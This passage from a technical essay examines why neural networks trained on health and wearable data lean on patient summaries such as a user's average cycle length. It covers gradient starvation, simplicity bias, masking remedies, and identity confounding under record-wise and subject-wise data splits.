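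Other results are more encouraging. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* followed people for a year and reports that models beat a simple personal baseline for about three quarters of them. The study had few participants, and some of the gains were statistically significant but tiny. Results also vary from person to person. In *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context*, models explained only 6% of the variance in mood on average. They explained 30% of the variance in negative mood for one participant but did worse than a baseline for others. The signal can therefore be useful for some people even when the average user lift is near zero.

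A personalised model may score well even if the sensor data contributes little. The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes a year-long study of 24 young adults in which most of a model's predictive power came from knowing who the participant was, and little came from the participants' individual patterns of behaviour.

### Does a regular majority cause the shortcut?

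The number of regular patients may explain why a network neglects signals, depending on how its training loss counts errors. If most users of a period app have steady cycles, their personal averages are right for nearly everyone, and learning to predict the few irregular users may reduce the loss only slightly.

Suppose 90% of users are regular, with a standard deviation of 1.5 days around their own average, and 10% are irregular, with a standard deviation of 6 days. Each user contributes the same number of cycles, and the departures follow a normal distribution, for which the mean absolute error is about 0.8 standard deviations. The personal average then leaves these errors:

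| Measure of error | From regular users | From irregular users | Irregular users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.03 | 0.1 × 36 = 3.60 | 64% |
| Absolute error | 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08 | 0.1 × 4.79 = 0.48 | 31% |
| Squared error divided by the user's own variance | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 10% |

With squared error, the irregular 10% of users account for almost two thirds of the loss. A network that learned to use temperatures for these users alone could in principle remove most of the total error, so the claim that the regular majority outweighs them is wrong. The claim is more plausible for absolute error, where regular users account for 69% of the loss. It is strongest when developers rescale each user's outcomes by her own standard deviation before training (last row), because irregular users then count only in proportion to their numbers.

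These shares describe the error that the average leaves, and a signal may not remove the same proportion of it in both groups. If temperatures explain 30% of the within-person variance for everyone, the irregular users' share of the possible improvement equals their share of the error. The root mean squared error falls from 6 to about 5 days for an irregular user and from 1.5 to about 1.25 days for a regular one, so the reduction in days is four times as large for the irregular user. But if much of the irregularity comes from faulty records, the temperatures cannot predict it, and the potential improvement is smaller.

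A majority of regular patients can still contribute to a shortcut, because the order in which gradient descent learns from its inputs also matters. It can also help hide the shortcut, since the average error over all patients may be low while the error for irregular patients is large. But the proportion of regular patients does not by itself show that the signal could not have improved the network's predictions.

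### How cycle lengths vary among app users

Real users do not fall neatly into steady and erratic groups. In *Characterizing physiological and symptomatic variation in menstrual cycles*, Li, Urteaga and colleagues (2020) analysed 4.9 million cycles from 378,694 users of the app Clue, aged 21 to 33 and not using hormonal contraception. They calculated each user's median difference in length between consecutive cycles, which was three days or less for half of all users. If cycle lengths are independent and roughly normal, a median difference of three days corresponds to a standard deviation of about three days, twice that of the regular users in the example above.

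Li and colleagues called users with a median difference of more than nine days "consistently highly variable". These made up 7.7% of users but only 3.7% of cycles. They had recorded about six cycles each, compared with more than thirteen for the others, partly because their cycles were longer (37 days on average, compared with 29.5) and partly because they had tracked for less time. Chance may also have placed some users in this group, since a median of two or three differences is more likely to exceed nine days by accident than a median of twelve.

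The loss depends on whether users or cycles are weighted equally. The median difference averaged 17.5 days in the highly variable group and 3.0 days in the rest. If each group's standard deviation is proportional to this figure and all users within a group are alike, the highly variable users account for about 73% of the personal average's squared error when users are weighted equally. Their share falls to about 56% when cycles are weighted equally, as happens when developers pool the cycles for training. Their share of the absolute error falls from 32% to 18%. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the example with 90% regular users was approximately right.

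Users who are usually regular also have some irregular cycles. Li and colleagues recorded each user's largest difference in length between consecutive cycles. The median was eight days among users who were not highly variable, so about half of them had at least one change of eight days or more, usually within a record of about a dozen cycles. An app that relied on the average would predict well for these users in most months and badly in one or two.

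Cunningham, Pal and colleagues (2024) studied 19.3 million users of the app Flo, aged 18 to 55, in *Chronicling menstrual cycle patterns across the reproductive lifespan with real-world data*. They classed 18% as irregular, based on the gap between each user's longest and shortest cycles. The standard deviation of a user's cycle lengths averaged 4.0 days, but it varied greatly between users, with a standard deviation of 4.7 days. Since a user's standard deviation cannot be negative, so much spread around an average of 4.0 days means that a long tail of users had very variable cycles.

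Their figures also allow a rough calculation of the ICC. The average within-person variance equals the squared mean of the within-person standard deviations plus the variance of those standard deviations, which is 4.01² + 4.74², or about 38.5. The users' average cycle lengths had a standard deviation of 3.24 days, so the between-person variance is at most 10.5. The ICC is therefore about 0.2 or less, so a personal average explains no more than about a fifth of the total variance.

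The ICC can be low even when most users are regular, meaning that their own cycles vary little. A high ICC requires this within-person variation to be small compared with the differences between people. Most users' average cycles are close to four weeks, so between-person variance is small, and the highly variable users add a great deal of within-person variance to the pooled total. The personal average can therefore be within two or three days for a typical user and still have a poor pooled score.

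App records also inflate within-person variation, because the app records two cycles as one when a user forgets to log a period. If a woman has thirteen cycles of exactly 28 days and fails to log one period in the middle, her record shows eleven cycles of 28 days and one of 56, with a standard deviation of about 8 days. Cunningham and colleagues removed cycles shorter than 10 days but kept all long ones, because they expected genuinely long cycles in older users. Li and colleagues excluded cycles in which the user seemed to have stopped tracking.

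*SkipTrack* (Duttweiler, Asokan and colleagues, 2025) estimates these omissions with a statistical model that treats a user's typical cycle length and her regularity as separate quantities. In the paper's example, a recorded cycle of 55 days is almost certainly two cycles if the user's other cycles lasted 28, 30, 29 and 32 days, but it could well be real if they lasted 24, 30, 46 and 28 days. Forgotten entries are therefore hardest to recognise in the records of irregular users, which a developer would most want to use to test whether temperature improves on the personal average.

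### Regularity, autocorrelation and periodicity

A patient's history can make the next value easy to predict in ways that have nothing to do with a small within-person variation. One of these is autocorrelation, which means that a value resembles the one just before it. Let φ be the correlation between a patient's consecutive departures from their average. Predicting that the next value will equal the last one then has an expected squared error of

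2(1 − φ)σ_w²

compared with σ_w² for the personal average. If φ is 0, repeating the last value doubles the squared error. If φ is above 0.5, it beats the average. The best linear prediction from the average and the last value starts at the patient's average and adds φ times the last departure, which brings the error down to (1 − φ²)σ_w².

Both situations occur in health data. Allgaier and Pryss found that the user's last answer was the best simple prediction in four datasets and the user's typical answer was the best in three. The last answer was best in all three datasets where the median gap between questionnaires was a day or less, and the typical answer was best in three of the four where the gap was one to two weeks. This fits the idea that a person's state carries over from morning to evening but fades over a week, though seven datasets are too few to confirm it. Asselbergs and colleagues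 found that adding the mood of the previous two days to the student's mean reduced the squared error on the ten-point scale only from 0.41 to 0.40, so these students' moods were fairly regular but not strongly autocorrelated.

The last value changes over time, so it is not a summary feature, and a model that repeats it does follow the patient to some extent. When depression returns, such a model is wrong at the first bad reading and then adjusts, whereas a fixed average stays wrong until the episode ends. But repeating the last value gives no advance warning, and it can produce a positive user lift without sensor data. The transformer tested by Zhu and colleagues received past ratings as well as phone data, so some of its improvement over the personal mean may have come from autocorrelation. Comparing it with the last value, or with a mixture of the last value and the average, would help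 to separate the effect of autocorrelation from that of the phone data.

Periodicity, in contrast, means that a pattern repeats at a fixed interval, as body temperature does over a day. A periodic series can be perfectly predictable even though both simple rules do badly. If a user's cycles alternated between 26 and 30 days, predicting her average of 28 would be off by two days every time and repeating her last cycle would be off by four, but a rule based on the alternation would make no errors.

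DeMasi and colleagues note that a baseline can also use trivial factors such as the time of day. For a periodic outcome, the most important comparison is with a baseline that uses timing. Suppose an app has to predict tonight's skin temperature for a user whose temperature is 0.4 °C higher after ovulation than before it. Her overall average would be wrong by about 0.2 °C on most nights, so almost any model given the day of her cycle would beat it. If she normally ovulates around day 15, a baseline that uses only the day of her cycle would predict most nights well. But in a month when she ovulates on day 22, that baseline would predict the rise a week too early, and so would a model that had learned only the calendar.

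## Why training favours the summary, and what counteracts it

When patients are regular, there is little error left for the signal to remove, but a network may also fail to use a signal that could reduce its error. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains almost all neural networks, partly explains this failure. It starts from small random weights and repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An input that quickly lowers the loss gains influence early. Whether the other inputs catch up depends on the loss, the network and the length of training.

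### Two inputs, two speeds

The simplest case is a linear regression on two uncorrelated inputs. One is a patient summary and the other is a feature of the signal, such as the change in temperature since last week. Both help to predict the outcome. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the loss is half the mean squared error, each weight w moves towards its best value w* at the rate

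dw/dt = λ(w* − w)

where λ is the variance of that input. A weight that starts at zero then follows

w(t) = w*(1 − exp(−λt))

Suppose λ is 1 for the summary and 0.05 for the signal feature. At t = 5, the summary's weight has reached 99% of its best value and the signal feature's only 22%. By then the signal feature has removed about 39% of the squared error it could remove. Its weight reaches 99% only at t = 92.

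Developers often guard against overfitting with early stopping, which means ending training once the error on held-out patients has nearly stopped falling. At t = 5 the summary can reduce the error very little further and the total error is falling slowly, so a developer could easily stop there and leave the signal underused. If training continued, both weights would reach their best values and the model would no longer neglect the signal.

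Rescaling the signal feature to a variance of 1 would make both weights grow equally fast, but a signal consists of many correlated values, and rescaling each value does not equalise the variances of their combinations. For example, a user's temperature on two nights might have a variance of 1 on each night and a correlation of 0.95 across users, because some people are always warmer than others. The sum and the difference of the two temperatures, each divided by √2, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.95 and 0.05. The sum reflects the user's usual level, and the difference shows whether the temperature has changed. At t = 5, the weight on the level has almost reached its final value, while the weight on the change has reached 22% of its final value.

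If the departures on different nights are independent, the correlation of 0.95 is also the intraclass correlation of the temperatures. The more regular the users' temperatures are, the more slowly gradient descent learns from changes in them, even without a summary column.

Deeper networks without nonlinear steps behave similarly. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that such networks learn patterns one after another, starting with those most strongly correlated with the outcome. This result relies on simplifying assumptions about the inputs and the starting weights. The order also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of the optimiser Muon, and proves that it learns all the patterns at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weakest first.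 This could help a model learn a weak signal, but the proof covers only linear networks, and the paper treats losing the usual order as a drawback.

### When more training does not help

A network can still neglect the signal when training ends if the outcome is a yes-or-no event, such as a period starting within 24 hours. Networks for such outcomes usually minimise cross-entropy, which is −log p for each case, where p is the probability the network gave to what happened. Each case influences the weights in proportion to 1 − p, which falls from about 0.5 at the start of training to 0.01 once the average cycle length has raised p to 0.99. After that, the case does very little to improve the network's use of temperatures. In the regression with squared error, by contrast, the summary had no effect on how fast the signal's weight grew.

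*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It showed that when one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some, the frequent feature slows learning of the rarer one. The inputs of a period app are roughly similar, because the average is informative every month, while the temperatures add much only when ovulation is early or late.

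*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. It proves that in a two-class problem with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights, the stronger of two weakly coupled features always starves the weaker one. The theorem describes the point at which the loss is lowest, so longer training does not undo the effect. The proof assumes a linearised network, which is an approximation for very wide networks, and it shows that the response to the weaker feature is reduced, though not necessarily to zero.

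A small experiment in the same paper shows a more extreme outcome. A network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could fit through a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout (which switches off random units during training), a penalty on large weights and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

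Spectral decoupling, the remedy proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, did restore it. It replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large raw outputs, so that a strong feature cannot push the predictions so close to certainty. This probably makes the predicted probabilities too cautious, which matters if a doctor reads them as risks. According to the paper, starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting when the same strong feature dominates in the training and test data.

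Patient summaries rarely separate outcomes as cleanly as the line in that experiment. When a user's period comes a week late, an app that relies on her average cycle length makes a confident but wrong prediction. The probability p it gave to the correct outcome is small, so the case has a large influence on the weights. Such cases might teach the network to use users' temperatures.

### A simple feature that is right 95% of the time

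Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested almost exactly this situation with artificial data. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needed fewer straight pieces to classify well with it. Their simple feature could classify 95% of examples correctly with one cut-off. Each of the other features could classify every example correctly, but the two classes alternated along it in seven bands.

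The best possible accuracy was therefore 95% with the simple feature alone and 100% with all the features, so the complex features had an added value of 5 percentage points. Networks with one or two hidden layers reached a test accuracy of only 94% to 95%, and scrambling all the complex features did not change their predictions. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not help. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100% with the same number of examples, so neither the amount of data nor the size of the networks had prevented them from learning the complex features.

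The networks probably memorised most of the 5% of examples that the simple feature got wrong. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of these examples, but they had not learned the rule that would have classified new ones correctly. A network could treat late periods in the same way, by fitting the particular users who had them in the training data.

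In other experiments, the simple feature and up to 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, yet the networks used only the simple feature. The result held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and gated recurrent units, the type of network used for the nightly data in *FemWear*. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of it for networks with one hidden layer, trained on one simple feature, one slightly more complex feature and noise. Their theorem covers a fixed number of training steps and uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any example that the network classifies with enough margin. We can therefore infer little from it about very long training with other losses.

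These results may not apply to patients, mainly because a temperature rise looks nothing like seven alternating bands. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that such studies used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and it offers one for networks with a single hidden layer. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature.

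### Availability and predictivity

A feature can be easy to learn from for reasons other than simplicity. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated examples from two hidden features. The core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature was no more predictive but more available. They made a feature more available by scaling it up, and less available by passing it through layers of random nonlinear functions.

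The two features were correlated, so even the best possible classifier would rely somewhat on the shortcut feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtracted the best classifier's reliance on it from the network's and called the difference shortcut bias. The same correction would suit clinical models.

When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the available one. They could still do so when its accuracy was only 85%, if its scale was 64 times as large. The bias grew with network depth, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. Linear models had little bias, which agrees with the regression example, where both weights eventually reach their best values. Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference between linear and nonlinear networks mathematically, using an approximation for very wide two-layer networks.

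In these terms, a supplied average is highly available and a small shift in noisy temperatures is much less so. Rescaling the inputs can remove a difference in scale, but it does not make the shift easier to find. Developers often copy a patient's age or average to every time step so that a sequence network can read it alongside the signal. This may widen the gap in availability, since Hermann and colleagues count such repetition as a form of amplification.

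### Networks with several branches

A network may instead process each input in its own branch, as many clinical models do. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed the greedy learner hypothesis, which holds that such networks come to rely on the input they learn from fastest and then stop learning from the others. They tested the hypothesis experimentally but did not prove it.

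Wu and colleagues mainly measure the share of its accuracy that one branch loses when it no longer receives information from the other input. One of their networks recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth information, while the depth branch lost 1% without the colour information. But changing the training to balance the two inputs raised accuracy only from 79.8% to 80.2%, which suggests that the colour video was largely redundant.

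Their experiment with handwritten digits is clearer. Each example had a grey image and a coloured one, and the colour was strongly correlated with the digit in the training data but only weakly in the test data. A network trained on the grey images alone was right for 99% of test examples, but one trained on both was right for only 45%, even though it had all the information that the first one had.

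Wu and colleagues also gave networks two copies of the same image. Many networks relied mainly on one copy, but which one varied by chance between training runs. With two different inputs, the networks tended to favour the same input across runs, as the hypothesis predicts. In a task with three-dimensional objects, a stronger penalty on the weights increased the imbalance. Developers with data from few patients often use such penalties to reduce overfitting, so they may also be making their models neglect the signal more.

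Later work has looked at why the imbalance persists. *RollingQ* (2025) tracked transformers that received sound and video. The branch whose input received more of the network's attention also received larger gradients, and continued to do so as the overall loss fell. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites a theoretical result that learning from a single input early in training can leave a lasting bias, which rescaling the gradients does not fully correct. All these experiments compared two rich inputs, such as images or sound. A patient summary is a single constant and is probably even faster to learn from, but that remains an inference.

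### One spike in a time series

In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) introduced a shortcut into GunPoint, one of their datasets, which contains recordings of two kinds of hand movement. They added a small spike at the first time point of every training series in one class and left the other class and the test data unchanged. The accuracy of a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, fell from 90% to 49%. If the network relied on the spike to identify one class, it would assign nearly every test series to the other, which would explain the near-chance accuracy.

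Ibarra and colleagues repeated the procedure on 40 two-class datasets, including several of electrocardiograms, and judged from the test loss that at least 24 were clearly affected. They then looked for the shortcut by checking whether the loss was unusually sensitive to a single time point. This method identified the altered class in 19 of the 24 affected datasets and raised no false alarms on the original versions.

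The experiment shows that a spike can be enough to make a network neglect the rest of a series, but it is more extreme than the clinical case. The spike identified the class perfectly during training and was then absent. A user's average cycle length is a less reliable predictor but remains available after training, so it would be much harder to tell from an app's overall accuracy that it relied on that average.

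### Pretraining without outcomes

Many recent models for wearable data first learn from recordings with no outcome attached. In this self-supervised pretraining, the network solves an artificial task, such as filling in a hidden part of the recording. Developers later train a small model on the numbers the network produces. The artificial task can also have shortcuts.

*WavesFM* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two shortcuts. The model divides a week of pulse waves and movement data into 2,016 five-minute bins, represents each bin as a list of numbers, and learns to reconstruct hidden bins from visible ones. In the interpolation shortcut, the network fills a gap by blending the neighbouring bins, which works because physiological states change slowly. In the identity shortcut, the encoder, whose output developers will later use, passes the visible bins on unchanged and leaves the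 reconstruction to the decoder, which they will discard.

Cao and colleagues blocked interpolation by leaving only 12.5% of the bins visible, in runs of one, two or four. The average gap is about 35 minutes with single bins and well over two hours with runs of four. They countered the identity shortcut with a two-branch decoder. One branch has access to each visible bin, while the other receives only the average of the encoder's outputs over the whole week, plus the time of day and day of the week of each hidden bin, so the encoder has to produce an informative summary.

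They tested these choices by changing them. Removing either branch made the model worse at predicting health conditions and other traits. So did leaving 50% of the bins visible instead of 12.5% or 25%, which worked about equally well. These results support the design, but they are indirect evidence that the two shortcuts had affected training.

A model can still fail to follow changes in a patient after interpolation is blocked. Given an average for the week and the time of day, the second branch can reconstruct much of a hidden afternoon from the person's usual afternoons. The tests would not have revealed this, because all 58 outcomes were lasting characteristics, such as obesity or the use of a drug, and Cao and colleagues averaged each person's weeks before predicting the outcomes. WavesFM beat an average of its short segments on 46 of the 58, so the order and timing of the signal contain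 information about stable traits. These results do not show how well the model would detect that someone had fallen ill.

The first stage of WavesFM training favours stable traits more directly. It uses contrastive training, which makes the representations of 15-second segments similar if they come from the same person at different times, and different if they come from different people. Cao and colleagues take this pairing from *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals*, by Abbaspourazad and colleagues (2024). A feature that differs between people but stays the same within each person is ideal for the task. A feature that changes when someone has a fever makes two segments from that person less alike, which increases the loss. Cao and colleagues intend this to filter out passing disturbances, but a later model may need to detect a passing change.

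Some changes remain despite the incentive. The segment representations in WavesFM still differed between sleep and waking hours, although the task did not reward that distinction. Subtler changes may be lost, and Cao and colleagues freeze the first stage before training the second, so the second stage cannot recover them.

### Hiding the summary

The most obvious remedy is to train without the summary. The best evidence for it is the experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which networks improved from 95% to 100% once the simple feature was removed. But the complex features in that experiment were perfectly predictive, so removing the simple one lost no useful information. Patient signals are rarely so informative. For the app users, for example, averages explain 80% of the variance in cycle length, and temperatures explain 30% of the rest. A model that used temperatures only to predict departures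 from each user's average would explain 6% of the total variance. Deleting the summary column may also fail to remove the summary, because a network can often recover it from the signal or from the way staff recorded the signal.

A milder version hides the summary in a random share p of the training examples, usually by replacing it with the average over all patients. Training then minimises

(1 − p) L(S, X) + p L(X)

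where L(S, X) is the loss with both inputs and L(X) is the loss with the signal alone. The second term can fall only if the network learns from the signal, and the summary remains available when the model is in use.

Wu and colleagues tested a similar method. At random training steps, they replaced the information one branch received from the other with its average. On the coloured digits, accuracy rose from 45% to 74%. A guided version, which intervened only when the network was learning much faster from one input, reached 91%. The final prediction averaged the outputs of two branches, one of which saw the misleading colour. The branch for the grey images reached 99% on its own.

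The benefits were much smaller where the test data resembled the training data. The random version improved recognition of three-dimensional objects from 90.1% to 91.4% and made no clear difference to recognition of hand gestures. Ordinary dropout hides random units instead of a chosen input, so its failure in *Gradient Starvation* is not evidence against this technique.

Even when random hiding works as intended, a network that can detect when the summary is missing can learn one rule for those examples and another for the rest. It may then predict well from temperatures when the average is hidden but still ignore them when the average is present, as it always is in normal use. Developers also have to choose p, and a high value makes the network rely too little on a summary that is usually right.

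### Predicting the departure

Developers can also change the training target from the next cycle's length to its difference from the user's average. The app then adds the average back to the network's output. A network that learns nothing outputs zero, so the app predicts the user's average.

In the regression with two inputs, subtracting the summary's contribution first does not speed up learning. The signal's weight still grows as 1 − exp(−0.05t) and reaches only 22% of its final value by t = 5. But the developer now sees an error that consists entirely of departures. In the example with the 80% share, the temperatures reduce this remaining error by 30%, whereas before they reduced the error by 6% of the variance in cycle length. A developer is less likely to stop training while the error is still falling noticeably, and can raise the learning rate to suit the smaller target.

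This arithmetic, the main argument for the method, applies to squared error. For a yes-or-no outcome, starting from the baseline's probability would not prevent gradient starvation, because the confident cases would have little influence on training from the first step. A better approach would be to redefine the event, for example as a period that starts more than three days later than usual for that user.

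Subtracting a user's average from the target also carries any error in that average into the target. Suppose her only recorded cycle was five days longer than the population mean, and the between-person and within-person variances are 9 and 2.25. Her true average is probably about four days above the mean, so her next cycle should be about a day shorter than her recorded one. A network that receives the summary can predict this correction without using her temperatures. The problem shrinks as her record grows, but a new user has no personal average to subtract.

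### Giving irregular patients more weight

Developers can also multiply the loss of irregular patients so that errors on them count for more. How much this can change depends on the loss function. In the earlier example, where 10% of patients are irregular, those patients already account for most of the squared error, so it is hard to justify extra weight as a way to make their errors count. With absolute error, a weight of 2.25 would give the two groups equal shares of the loss. If developers have rescaled each patient's outcomes by that patient's own standard deviation, equal shares would require a weight of 9.

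Larger weights make the results depend on fewer people. By a standard approximation for weighted averages, a weight of 2.25 reduces the dataset's effective size to about 90% of the original, and a weight of 9 reduces it to 36%. The extra weight also falls on the records that contain the most mistakes, since a forgotten entry makes a regular user look irregular. A large network may also memorise the heavily weighted patients, as Shah and colleagues' networks apparently did with the examples that contradicted the simple feature.

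*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can perform worse on one group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex to learn. Irregular patients may well be such a group. Domain-generalisation training, which looks for rules that hold across several groups, also has limits.

### Masking longer stretches

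For models that learn by filling gaps, the natural remedy is to hide more of the record. In WavesFM, Cao and colleagues found that hiding 75% or 87.5% of the bins gave better representations than hiding half. Because they varied the visible share, the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer gaps. The benefit seems to level off, since the results for 75% and 87.5% did not clearly differ.

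Gaps can also be too long. If one night in the middle of a menstrual cycle is hidden, the model can fill it in by averaging the temperatures from the nights on either side. If five nights around ovulation are hidden, it has to estimate when the rise began from the surrounding temperatures. But if most of the month is hidden, the visible nights may not reveal when the patient ovulated, and the best available guess is her usual temperature for that day of the cycle.

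## How patient identity and recording practice act as summaries

A model can sometimes infer a patient summary even after the summary column is deleted from its inputs. Suppose a period app's network receives only a year of nightly temperatures, without the user's average cycle length or the dates of past periods. The network can still work out the usual cycle length by counting the nights from one rise after ovulation to the next. This is an implicit summary, a constant for each patient that a network recovers from the signal rather than receiving as an input.

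This is harmless in itself, but it can mislead developers. If the app predicts equally well without the column, they may conclude that it now follows changes in temperature, when it may still be predicting the same 28 days. A network can also recover much more than cycle length, including the patient's identity and age and how the hospital collected the data.

### Recognising the patient

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) cut EEG recordings into two-second segments and calculated the strength of each frequency band at each electrode. For 15 people recorded on four days over more than six months, differences between people accounted for 70.2% of the variance in these features, and differences between days for only 2.4%. In a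 second dataset of 103 people, differences between people accounted for 80.7%.

These shares are average intraclass correlations, so EEG features are far more regular than the cycle lengths of app users. Ugail and colleagues estimated the correlations from averages over dozens of segments in the larger group and hundreds in the smaller one, so a single segment probably reveals less about the person. Even so, a classifier trained on the first day identified the right person 75% of the time on day 200, compared with 6.7% for guessing.

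Recognising a person helps a model only if it has already learned something about that person's outcome, which depends on how researchers divide the data. A record-wise split assigns each recording to the training or test data at random, so most people have recordings in both. A subject-wise split puts all of a person's recordings in either the training data or the test data.

A diagnosis is usually the same in all of a person's recordings. With a record-wise split, a model that learned in training that a person has depression only needs to recognise that person in the test data. If the outcome changes from day to day, as mood does, recognising the person still lets the model predict their average, which is enough to match the personal baseline without using anything else in the signal.

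Ugail and colleagues measured the effect with recordings from 33 people with major depression and 30 healthy controls. They trained a logistic regression to detect depression and scored it both on single segments and on each person's average prediction. They also trained a classifier, without giving it any diagnoses, to identify the person each recording came from, then looked up the diagnosis of the person it picked.

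| Classifier and split | AUROC for segments | AUROC for people |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, record-wise | 0.9996 | 1.000 |
| Depression, subject-wise | 0.939 | 0.959 |
| Identity only, record-wise | not reported | 1.000 |

A classifier could therefore produce the record-wise result just by recognising people, although this does not prove that the depression classifier did so. The subject-wise scores are still high, so some difference between the two groups also holds in new people. That difference could be depression, but it could also be age or recording conditions.

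The record-wise score also looks more dependable than it is, because it varies little between random splits. Over ten splits, the standard deviation of the segment-level AUROC was 0.0004 with record-wise splitting and 0.045 with subject-wise splitting.

### Shuffling diagnoses between patients

In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) call this problem identity confounding and devise a test for it. They shuffle the diagnoses between patients, giving all of a patient's recordings the same new label, then train and test a model with a record-wise split.

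The shuffled labels are unrelated to the disease, so the model cannot learn to detect it from them. But each patient has the same label in the training and test data, so a model that recognises patients can still score well. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a distribution of scores. If the distribution is centred on an AUROC of 0.5, recognising patients gives the model no advantage. The further the distribution lies above 0.5, the stronger the identity confounding.

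The same distribution helps show whether the model has learned anything about the disease. If it has, it should score higher with the true diagnoses than with nearly all the shuffled ones. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that score at least as high as the true diagnoses.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease in which participants recorded their voices and tapped on the screen. With voice recordings from 11 patients and 11 controls, the shuffled scores were centred on 0.95. The score with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled scores, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about Parkinson's disease and was mostly recognising voices. With tapping data from 22 people, the score with the true diagnoses lay in the tail of the shuffled scores, so that classifier had learned something about the disease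 as well.

The shuffled scores tended to be lower in larger groups, which went up to 240 people for voice and 290 for tapping. Chaibub Neto and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling more people apart. However, the largest groups included people with as few as 10 recordings, while everyone in the smallest groups had at least 100, so the models also had less data on each person to learn from.

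Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, used the test on 1,600 hand movements by 20 autistic and 20 typically developing children. With a record-wise split, their classifier identified the group with 100% accuracy, even when its training data came from only four children. That score was not significantly higher than the scores with shuffled diagnoses (p = 0.17), so it was not evidence that the movements contained information about autism. With a subject-wise split, accuracy fell to 75%, but this was still above chance and showed that the movements did contain such information.

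The test in this form works only if each patient has a single label. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that restricted shuffles might extend it to outcomes that change, but leave this to later work. For mood or cycle length, user lift is a simpler check, because it subtracts what a model could achieve by predicting each person's average.

### When a subject-wise split is the wrong choice

Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend subject-wise splits for diagnostic models. Saeb and colleagues recommended the same in an earlier article and found record-wise splits in 28 of the 62 papers they reviewed. Two reviewers of that article published their reservations in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*.

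Little argues that a subject-wise split can make a model look worse than it is. If each person's data form a separate cluster, removing a person from the training data may remove a pattern that the model needs. The test data then come from a different distribution, and the model underfits. A gap between record-wise and subject-wise scores could therefore come from underfitting as well as identity confounding. He also notes that a subject-wise split leaves other confounders in place. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can score well on new people by detecting signs of age.

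The second point is clearly right. The first is weaker when the model is meant for new patients, because they will also differ from the people in the training data, so the lower score is a reasonable guide to how the model will perform on them. Underfitting also cannot explain why the scores with shuffled diagnoses were well above 0.5, since those labels contain no pattern of disease for the model to miss. Chaibub Neto and colleagues did find some underfitting with subject-wise splits, and they expect data from more people to reduce it.

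Varoquaux recommends choosing the split to suit the model's purpose. A model that diagnoses new patients needs a subject-wise test, but one that follows a patient over time may adapt to that patient's data, so a fair test holds out later measurements instead of whole patients. For example, developers of a period app that already has a year of a user's cycles can train it on her earlier cycles and test it on her later ones. The model's score will then include everything that her average can predict, so it needs to beat the personal baseline before anyone credits the temperatures.

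### Reading age, sex and illness from hospital records

A subject-wise split prevents a model from using what it learned about particular people, but the model could still use a new patient's age, sex and medical history if it can infer them from the signal. In *Learning and DiSentangling Patient Static Information from Time-series Electronic HEalth Record (STEER)*, Liao and Voldman (2023) examined how much of this information a network can recover from intensive care measurements.

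Liao and Voldman used 38,766 records from MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. Their networks received only the time series and learned to predict either death in hospital or the SOFA score, an hourly rating of organ failure from 0 to 24. They then trained new models to predict 18 fixed traits from the numbers computed in the networks' hidden layers. For comparison, they also predicted the traits directly from the time series. They then applied the models to eICU, a database from other hospitals, without retraining them.

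The AUROCs for five of the traits are below. The last two columns use the hidden layers of a Transformer trained to predict death.

| Trait | From the time series | From the hidden layers | From the hidden layers, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.857 | 0.851 | 0.729 |
| Age above or below 67 | 0.876 | 0.869 | 0.786 |
| Self-reported race | 0.833 | 0.810 | 0.767 |
| Kidney disease | 0.923 | 0.908 | 0.830 |
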